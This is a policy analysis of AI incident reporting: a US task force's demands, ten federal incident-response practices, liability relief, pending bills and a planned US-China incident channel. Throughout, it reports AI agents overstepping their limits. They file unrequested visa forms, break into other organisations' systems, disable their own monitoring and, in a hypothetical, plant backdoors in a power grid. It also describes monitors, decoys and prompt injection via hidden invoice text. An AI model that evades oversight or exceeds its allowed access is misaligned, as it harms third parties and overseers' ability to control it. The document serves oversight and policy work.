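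CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the milestones the companies agreed to at a meeting on 3 December, none of which concerns reporting. The companies are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

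The administration had meanwhile set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official. On 9 October, after Anthropic revealed that a model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force said that notification was "not optional".

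The Polish news report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* (RMF24) says the task force called notification and repair a national security duty, and expected companies to cooperate with the organisations affected and with federal and state law enforcement. The report adds that Clayton told Anthropic to be fully open with the public as well as with those affected. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

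The statement probably has no legal force of its own. A federal agency can impose a binding duty only if Congress has given it the power, and it normally has to propose a rule and invite comments first. A task force can't skip these steps by issuing a statement. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports no indication of how the government would check compliance or what penalties a company might face.

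Companies still have reasons to comply. Ferguson can direct FTC investigations, and few AI companies want to upset a government that may become one of their largest customers. The FTC might also have a deception case against a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one. That could make a voluntary promise partly enforceable, but only if the promise is specific enough that breaking it would mislead people, and the accord may be too vague for that.

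### Who will design the reporting process

On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks, including "model control and accountability". According to Stan, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The system would be much broader than the accord, covering misuse by outsiders as well as agents that act on their own, and reporting might eventually be compulsory. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

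In November, Michael told the task force about his progress on national reporting standards, but accounts of the meeting don't include a deadline, a form or a definition of a reportable event. Until he settles these, a developer that wants to obey the October statement has to work out for itself which incidents to report and to whom.

CISA would be an obvious choice to receive the reports, since it already handles reports of cyberattacks. But Geller (2026) found in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the task force had given CISA no visible part in its work. A new system run from the Defense Department could have better access to classified intelligence, but it would have to build the company relationships that CISA already has.

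### The ten practices

CISA helped write the government's most detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It published the guidance on 16 October with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence.

The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They may also suit businesses that deploy such agents. NIST consulted members of its AI consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

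The table gives examples of what each practice involves, some of them from National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

| Stage | Practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need and restrict which parts of the network they can reach |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Run drills and open a channel for reports from affected outsiders |
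| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its harness and the network, and plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs and test whether they can defeat the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model's weights, its reasoning and any actions that the system blocked |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and revoke stolen credentials |
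| Recover | 7. Containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Warn them and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share further information voluntarily |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

Some of the practices address problems that arose in the summer's incidents. METR and Redwood had to use one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach to read the evidence about the breach. Practice 5 recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. It also recommends tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs. With these, the researchers would not have had to estimate when agents acted.

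Under Practice 7, a company recovering from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned an escape, the model might learn not to mention escapes there.

### What counts as an SI control incident

The guidance introduces the term *SI control incident* for a significant action that nobody told an agent to take and that compromises the operator's limits on the agent or oversight of it.

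| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| "one or more SI agents" | Hundreds of agents that act together can produce a single incident |
| "significant" | Trivial violations don't count, but the agencies left a common severity score for future work, so companies must draw the line themselves |
| "uninstructed" | Neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action |
| "compromise" | The agent has to weaken or get past a limit, so a failed attempt is probably a near miss |
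| "explicit or implicit" | Limits that the operator never wrote down also count |
| "imposed by the operator" | An agent that harms someone because its operator told it to falls outside the definition |
| "intended task scope" or "human oversight" | The limit must either define the agent's job or keep people in control of it |

The federal definition does not require harm, and it applies during development, testing and use. It would almost certainly cover the earlier example of a programming agent that switched off its monitoring and borrowed a university's server, because the agent went beyond its task and disabled its operator's oversight. Under California's law, whether the event qualified depended on whether the agent had deceived its developer and whether the danger of catastrophe had increased. The federal definition requires neither.

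The agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store on 5 July would count as a near miss under GovAI's proposals. It was probably already an incident under the federal definition, which doesn't require anyone outside the company to be affected.

The word "implicit" matters in cases such as the false murder tip. Anthropic's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms, so under a test that covered only explicit limits, the company might have argued that the model broke no rule. But unwritten limits are easier to dispute afterwards, because a company may change its view of what it intended once it knows that the answer determines whether it has an incident to report.

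The word "uninstructed" has the largest effect on which events qualify. Under a footnote, an agent's actions count as instructed if they result from a *prompt injection* (instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads) or from a hidden trigger that somebody deliberately built into the model. It is therefore not an SI control incident if the invoice agent sends a pharmacy's $60,000 to a thief because of hidden text in an invoice, but it is one if the agent finds a password in an email and decides to log in to a wholesaler's system.

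This distinction is justified because, as Hoefer argues, a jailbreak and an agent that crosses a boundary by itself are very different events, even though they can produce similar headlines. An attack calls for better defences against outsiders, while an uninstructed action suggests a problem with the model or the controls around it. The excluded events may also fall under NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to computer systems and the information they hold, whereas a control incident starts with the AI system's own behaviour.

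One event can be both, like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the guidance also includes control incidents that do not involve hacking, such as an AI system making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders or moving physical machinery in ways the operator did not permit.

The exclusion could cause problems because companies often can't tell at first whether an attacker directed an agent. They may also prefer to believe that one did, because being attacked is less embarrassing than losing control of a product. In some events, the attacker will have caused only part of what happened, as when hidden text tells an agent to send one file and the agent then disables its own monitoring. The agencies say that instructed actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the rest could still count as uninstructed.

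Agents that direct each other raise a related problem. Many of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack after reading messages from other agents. If those messages counted as instructions from an "adversarial source", the definition would exclude much of the incident that prompted the guidance. The agencies are very unlikely to have meant that, and the phrase "one or more SI agents" suggests that the group should be treated as a whole.

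An *SI control near-miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an SI control incident without becoming one. The AI Incident Database usually excludes cases in which the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. The federal definition doesn't exclude them, so developers could learn from near-miss reports which safeguards work.

### Telling victims, the government and the public

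Practice 8 recommends that developers notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties whose systems it used only to reach the final target. This would have covered the four other services whose accounts OpenAI's agents used in July. It also recommends that developers give the victim's security staff a timeline and transcripts, and share lessons with the companies that supplied the model, test or infrastructure. Practice 8 would recommend that the programming agent's developer tell the university about its server, which none of the three state laws would require.

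Under Practice 9, companies should first file compulsory reports, such as those to CISA and law enforcement. They should then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it broke into. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the Medicare breach mainly as a security vulnerability, so it would have been a poor example of such a report.

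Practice 10 calls for publishing details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "Feasible" and "appropriate" leave a lot to the company's judgment. Google might have argued that publishing its model's break-ins in May was not appropriate, and nobody could have fined it under the guidance.

The practices are voluntary, but *National Law Review* expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the evidence that lawyers request. A victim suing a developer could ask why the developer ignored a precaution that three federal agencies recommended. But developers that follow the guidance will preserve far more evidence that a victim could use. The guidance does not address legal privilege, which can protect some communications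 with lawyers from disclosure in court.

### Are the victims left out?

The guidance is written mostly for developers, although their agents have affected many organisations that weren't developing or testing AI. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive who counted about 30 published accounts estimates that half involved an outside party. He argues that the guidance leaves those victims exposed. The monitoring it recommends covers the model, harness, host computer and network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in someone else's systems. Under the guidance, developers revoke only the credentials they control, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

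He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. It makes little difference to a pharmacy that has lost $60,000 whether an attacker instructed the agent.

His company sells security services to potential victims, so he has an interest in this argument. The guidance does more for victims than he suggests. Practice 8 tells developers to notify victims and help their security staff, and practice 2 tells developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. However, a victim can use that channel only if it knows whose agent attacked it, which Hugging Face did not. The guidance also doesn't give victims any right to a notice or to the transcripts. A company that received neither would have to rely on its own logs or sue.

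The executive's most useful suggestion is that businesses publish their own near misses. A developer can see what its agent tried to do, but often only the business can see the effect on its systems. If victims also reported an agent's intrusion to CISA, as he advises, the government would have a second source, which could reveal incidents that the developer had missed or concealed.

### Relief from liability

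In November, the administration shifted its emphasis from warnings to incentives. The task force met on 12 November and recommended that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. Bloomberg attributed this to an unnamed official because the meeting was private. The limits would last 12 months and agencies might extend them, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of Bloomberg's report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

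The task force confirmed the main points in a public statement the next day. *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes the task force's argument that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". According to *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the relief would be for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

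The accounts differ on who would benefit. The official cited by Bloomberg presented the relief as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Uren describes it as leniency for organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks. The public statement supports Uren's description, because a passage quoted in Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* is about organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently.

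This difference affects which incidents companies have reason to report. In the Hugging Face case, the narrower version would protect Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the attack without a promise of protection. It would do little for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. A developer could claim the relief if someone stole its model, but it would have no new reason to report that its own agent had broken into a hospital.

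Even under the broader version, the task force could advise agencies but couldn't stop states or victims from suing. In the earlier invented example, sharing a flaw cost a company $3 million, half of it in legal exposure. If federal regulators accounted for $0.5 million of that exposure and all of them followed the advice, sharing would still cost $2.5 million.

It is also unclear whether the relief permanently covers reports made during the 12 months or only delays enforcement until the 12 months end. If it only delays enforcement, and a company reports an incident in October 2027, a month before the relief is due to end, an agency could open a case in December using the company's own report. Permanent protection would be worth much more to the company.

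### For and against immunity

Supporters of immunity argue that the government can't get the information it wants without it. In the Gold Eagle programme, three federal departments help AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators coordinate the repair of software flaws. The programme depends on companies voluntarily sharing vulnerabilities and information about how their models behave. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, expects companies to hesitate if sharing creates liability or antitrust problems (FDD, 2026).

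The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection, but CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that it was due to expire again in December.

Another argument is about fairness. Uren thinks it would be perverse to punish a company for security that was adequate a year ago but can't withstand today's attacks. This is a good reason to protect victims of attacks, but a weaker reason to protect developers, who create the agents and choose the test conditions.

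The main argument against immunity is that it can remove the incentive to prevent the next incident. Uren supports short-term leniency but compares it to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and would prefer policies that encourage organisations to adapt, such as more freedom to experiment with AI for defence. Immunity can also leave victims to pay for someone else's mistake. Clayton seemed to reject that result in October, when he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

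A compromise would protect the report but leave the underlying conduct open to investigation. SC Media's *One report, many missions* makes a related proposal for critical infrastructure, in which a company would send one complete report to CISA, and CISA would pass it to the other agencies that needed it. The report's legal protections would still apply after it was shared, and agencies could ask for more information if their work required it. This would help with duplication and liability, but a company would have to trust that investigators had not used its report to decide what to ask for.

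That trust will be hard to establish while other parts of the government prepare legal cases. Days after the companies signed the accord, the FTC moved towards legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to *Shorouk News*. Ferguson helps to lead the task force that wants companies to report more, and he also leads the FTC, which may use those reports against them. The aviation scheme avoids this conflict by having NASA collect the reports.

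The Justice Department set up its own unit, the Super Intelligence Task Force, in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the task force's functions include organising criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, recommending priorities and preparing guidance on prosecutions. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, so information could pass fairly easily between the two.

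The unit might not lead to more prosecutions. Other parts of the department are to notify it, when it asks, before they open investigations or bring charges involving AI. According to *National Law Review*, this could slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to approach. The memo also focuses heavily on misuse by foreign governments and criminals. Even so, a lawyer deciding whether to approve a candid report will probably pay more attention to the possibility of prosecution than to a task force's advice, especially because, as Hoefer notes, such a report can show what the company knew and when.

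CAISI and the NSA, which would receive the voluntary reports under practice 9, can't fine a developer. In that respect they resemble NASA. But a voluntary guidance document can't grant immunity or guarantee that the FTC and prosecutors will never see a report. Congress could provide both by law.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could also make reporting compulsory. The bills before it include the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act. One of two approaches that CNA described in September is a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Like the definition of an SI control incident, it would cover some events before they caused harm.

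The other proposal would create a "duty of care", requiring companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent their systems from causing harm. The secretary of commerce could demand evidence of these precautions. This might reveal weak controls before an incident, but the secretary would have to know what to ask for. A duty to report would work better for unexpected events, such as a model filing visa applications.

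Any bill introduced before the midterm elections of November 2026 will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. The task force's recommendations are due about six weeks later. If they favour mandatory reporting, a new bill could have the administration's support, but the Justice Department's unit has instructions to advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation". Companies would probably use the same phrase to argue for a narrow definition.

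### Can CAISSI handle the reports?

CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government adopted the term "super intelligence". It already tests frontier models and helps write guidance, and would also have to analyse incident reports. Published figures for its budget are inconsistent, so it is hard to judge how much of this work it can do.

A rough calculation suggests how many analysts CAISSI would need. The Mitiga executive tallied more than 80 incidents between July and October. If AI had 300 near misses for every incident, the upper estimate from healthcare, those four months would have produced about 24,000 near misses. At one working day per report, CAISSI would need about 280 analysts to read them all. If companies reported only one near miss in 100, about four analysts could handle both the near misses and the incidents.

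The ratio may be very different for AI, but the example shows how much depends on which near misses companies choose to report. A common severity score would help CAISSI find the serious ones, but developing one is among the tasks the agencies have left for later. Until then, each company will apply its own criteria, and two reports of a "significant" action may describe events of very different importance.

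## The incident channel between the United States and China

An AI agent that escapes from an American company may end up in a Chinese network, or the other way round. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither has since said publicly who runs it, and there is no sign that either has used it.

### The agreement and what followed

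The idea of an emergency line for AI goes back to a 2023 summit in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the first attempt failed at a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, where the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

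Economic officials discussed a channel in New York on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), and the two presidents approved it in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and an agreement "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text has "SI incidents" where the Chinese text has "AI incidents", and it sets the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November.

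CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use the term, but this matters little as long as both sides mean the same technology. The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. The September texts don't mention promptness or seriousness. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

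The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for more communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel.

Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, it would not cover how either should respond when a civilian company's AI agent breaks into the other country's systems.

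The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng would lead the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. It isn't clear whether that round took place.

### Who answers, and whether they have to

A working channel needs people at both ends who know what to do with a message. Elias Mercer found no public statement of who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026). In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would take place and who would attend. A spokesperson referred him to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

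Bessent and He are their countries' main trade negotiators. Their direct access to their presidents would help in a crisis, but the link to trade makes the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the two countries were arguing over new American restrictions on AI chips when their presidents met in Shenzhen. Either side could be tempted to withhold cooperation on AI safety to gain concessions on chips.

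The published texts do not oblige either government to send a warning or answer one. Even a bare acknowledgement would be useful, because an American official who sends a warning and hears nothing can't tell whether the right people in Beijing have read it, are still checking it or have decided not to believe it.

### An agent in a power company's network

The channel would matter most when one country has to decide whether an intrusion from the other is an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

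Suppose an American developer gives an AI agent a research question about electricity prices. The agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company, copies diagrams of the grid, saves some passwords and creates an account so it can return. Chinese investigators find the account. A foreign military preparing to cut off the power might have taken the same steps as the agent.

Washington could say that an intrusion was an accident, but it could say the same if it had ordered the attack, so a bare denial is weak evidence. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, 80 are accidents and 20 are attacks. Washington learns of 60 of the accidents in time to send a message, and it sends the same message as a cover story for 15 of the attacks. Beijing receives 75 messages, of which 60, or 80%, are true. But 80% of all the intrusions were accidents, so the messages don't help Beijing tell accidents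 from attacks.

Now suppose Beijing believes only messages that contain facts an attacker would rarely give up, and Washington sends such a message for just three of the attacks. Then 60 of the 63 messages are true, or 95%. But an intrusion without a message becomes more alarming, because these now consist of 20 accidents and 17 attacks, so nearly half are attacks, compared with a fifth before. A channel that works better therefore makes it more dangerous for a government not to know what its companies' agents are doing, since it can't report an accident it doesn't know about.

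The table shows what Washington could offer in the case of the power company.

| Information | Why Beijing might believe it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Every account and back door the agent left, and the passwords it took | An attacker would lose its access | Little, if the agent really acted alone |
| Times and network addresses | The power company can compare them with its own logs | How the developer's systems are arranged |
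| The security flaw the agent used | An attacker would lose a weapon | A flaw that American power companies may not have fixed yet |
| The agent's task, instructions and written reasoning | They may show that nobody told it to break in, though they are easy to forge | The design of tests and the abilities of an unreleased model |
| The model itself | Chinese experts could re-run the incident | The developer's most valuable secret |

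The list of accounts and back doors is the best choice, since an honest sender loses almost nothing by sharing it and the power company can use it to lock the agent out. An attacker could still reveal three back doors and keep a fourth, so the list doesn't prove that the sender is honest. Beijing would also reveal how good its monitoring is if it replied in detail and said when it noticed the agent.

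A false reassurance could be worse than silence, because the power company might stop searching while an attack continued. Once Beijing discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe the next message. An honest mistake could have the same effect. For example, OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was wrong about credentials. Australia is a US ally, but in the same situation Beijing might conclude that Washington had hoped to keep the passwords. A first message should therefore separate what the sender has confirmed from what it still has to check.

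A late message can also do harm. If Beijing had already retaliated, an explanation three weeks later would look like an excuse. If Beijing had blamed ordinary criminals and closed the case, the message would reveal that an American agent had been inside China's grid and that Washington might have known for some time. The power company would still benefit from learning about the extra account, so Washington should usually send the message and say when it found out.

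Beijing may well discover the intrusion first, as Hugging Face did in July. Beijing could then use the channel to ask whether the agent was American. Washington could call the half-dozen leading developers within hours, and they could search their records for the power company's network addresses. This would work much less well for models whose weights anyone can download, including many of the leading Chinese ones, because their developers can't see who is running them.

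### The record of earlier hotlines

The two countries already have a hotline between their leaders and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written by Karson and Koh for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains why these are poorly suited to AI. The people who answer have no specialist knowledge of AI, there are no agreed definitions or procedures, and a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice.

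These lines have also failed during crises. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American and a Chinese military plane collided near Hainan Island in 2001. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues in protest. China did not formally suspend the defence link, but Karson and Koh think the cancellations made it effectively unusable. The link also lay dormant in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

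In these cases, China's leaders stayed silent to show displeasure, not because of a problem with the equipment. They could do the same with an AI channel.

Karson and Koh recommend putting the channel in civilian agencies because they think political shocks would disrupt it less there than in military ones. This may help, but less than they hope, because in 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against drug trafficking, both of which civilian agencies handled. Their other suggestion, regular exchanges outside emergencies, seems more useful. Staff who send each other a routine message every week know that the line works and whom they are dealing with. If one side stopped replying, the other would also notice before a crisis made the silence dangerous.

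### Proposals for triggers, deadlines and contents

Karson and Koh wrote before the September agreement and call their recommendations provisional. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The channel would cover risks both countries share, such as loss of control, misuse by criminals and the theft of a model by a third party. Messages would be voluntary and limited to technical facts.

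They suggest the State Department could run the American end with help from CAISSI, the body that tests frontier models. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator, or the CAC could take the lead.

The proposed channel would not be used to decide who was responsible for an incident. This would avoid many arguments, but not all. If Washington says that a company's AI agent entered a power company's network without instructions, it is already making a claim about responsibility, and Beijing needs to assess that claim most.

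*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is more specific. A government would report an incident that caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour.

It would send a summary within 48 hours covering the model, the type of failure, the impact, whether the incident was contained and what would happen next. Reports would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A group of developers from both countries would review them.

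Some of these figures would not work well. If the invoice agent sent a thief $60,000 from each of four American pharmacies, the loss would be $240,000, and Washington would have to consider informing Beijing about a matter for the local police. The 48-hour deadline, however, could be too long, because officials who find an intruder in the power grid may have to decide how to respond within hours. It also runs from the incident rather than its discovery, so it could pass before anyone knows there is something to report. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach.

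In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the trigger could instead be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

Triolo's trigger fits the channel's purpose better, because a break-in can look like an attack before it has harmed anyone. But it would also include many trivial cases. The governments could reserve urgent messages for access to critical infrastructure, government networks or military systems, whether or not it caused damage, and exchange a list of the rest every month. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected the command and control of nuclear weapons, the message should quickly reach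 both leaders.

### What each government knows about its own companies

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that getting information from AI companies to their own governments is a more urgent problem than the channel itself, since neither country's companies currently give their government what it would need to warn the other. In the United States, such reports are still largely voluntary. If the victim of the Medicare breach had been a Chinese agency and Washington had relied on OpenAI to report the breach, Beijing would have waited at least 83 days for a warning.

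China has strict rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, cover events that harm networks, information systems or their data, whether caused by an attack, flaw, fault or human action. They sort incidents into four levels and require reports of the top three. A leak of a million people's personal data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to reach the lowest of those three.

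| Who reports | First report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The authority for their sector and the police |
| Central government bodies | 2 hours | Their own cybersecurity office |
| Other network operators | 4 hours | The CAC's provincial office |

The first report covers what happened, the harm, the response and a preliminary view of the cause. A fuller report is due within 30 days after the operator finishes responding. Under a limited form of safe harbour, an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. Penalties are heavier for operators that cause serious harm by concealing an incident.

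These deadlines are much shorter than those in the EU and the three US states, but they mainly apply to the organisation whose network was harmed. The power company would have an hour to report the American agent. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, the rules would not clearly require the developer to report it, because the damage was to someone else's network. The rules also don't cover dangerous behaviour that harms no network or data.

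Beijing has other ways to learn about incidents. It has broad power over technology companies, and Lee and Hedlin report that officials have visited Chinese AI developers to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. The CAC has also recently required security tests and safeguards against loss of control. But responsibility is split among several agencies, and China has no central body like CAISI. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's model or inspect its logs. An official who heard about an incident might therefore struggle to understand it well enough to explain it to Washington.

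Both governments are likely to hear about incidents from victims in their own countries before they hear from developers. At first, they may therefore use the channel more to ask each other questions than to issue warnings.

Triolo thinks both countries need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on how serious an incident must be for them to tell each other about it. Karson and Koh would start building a channel now, because it costs little but takes time, and the risks are growing quickly. They are probably right, as long as neither government promises more than it can deliver. If Beijing believes that Washington knows about every escaped agent, it will read too much into the absence of a warning.

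### When an incident should cross borders

Governments also need a way to choose which incidents to raise with other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of eight criteria that leads to one of three results. *Escalate* means the incident needs international coordination, *alert* means other countries should get information or support, and *discard* means no international response is necessary.

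The first criteria are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses. The next criteria are three events that call for escalation even if nobody has yet been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. This idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Later criteria are whether several small incidents share a cause, how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries' help, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

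The agent in the power company's network would probably qualify for immediate escalation because its developer had lost control of it, but California's law might not require a report.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. They marked five for escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI, marked two for an alert and discarded three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They worked less well for harm that builds up slowly across many countries, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, because such harm always meets the cross-border conditions and a permanent alarm is useless. For these cases, the researchers recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm. The exercise helps to find gaps, but the researchers chose the incidents themselves and had no independent standard for which ones deserved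 escalation.

Few countries could apply such criteria today. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also finds especially clear gaps in sharing risk information across borders and in practising for emergencies. Most members of its writing group work at Chinese institutions, but American and European critics have reached similar conclusions about their own governments.

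None of the main international bodies appears to run a working exchange of incident reports. The network of government AI safety institutes, to which China does not belong, works mainly on methods for testing models. The G7 group of wealthy democracies has a reporting framework, run by the OECD, in which companies describe their general approach to managing risks. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither is set up to send urgent warnings.

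China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In September, a journalist asked its foreign ministry whether accepting a narrow bilateral channel meant China was moving towards the American approach. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, the spokesperson repeated China's support for the UN and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

A bilateral channel is easier to set up than one with many countries, and the two countries have most of the leading developers. But it would leave out other governments. If the American agent had entered a power company in Indonesia, the channel would not have committed either country to telling the Indonesian government. The World Health Organization requires every country to have a contact point that it can reach at any hour, and there is no equivalent for AI.
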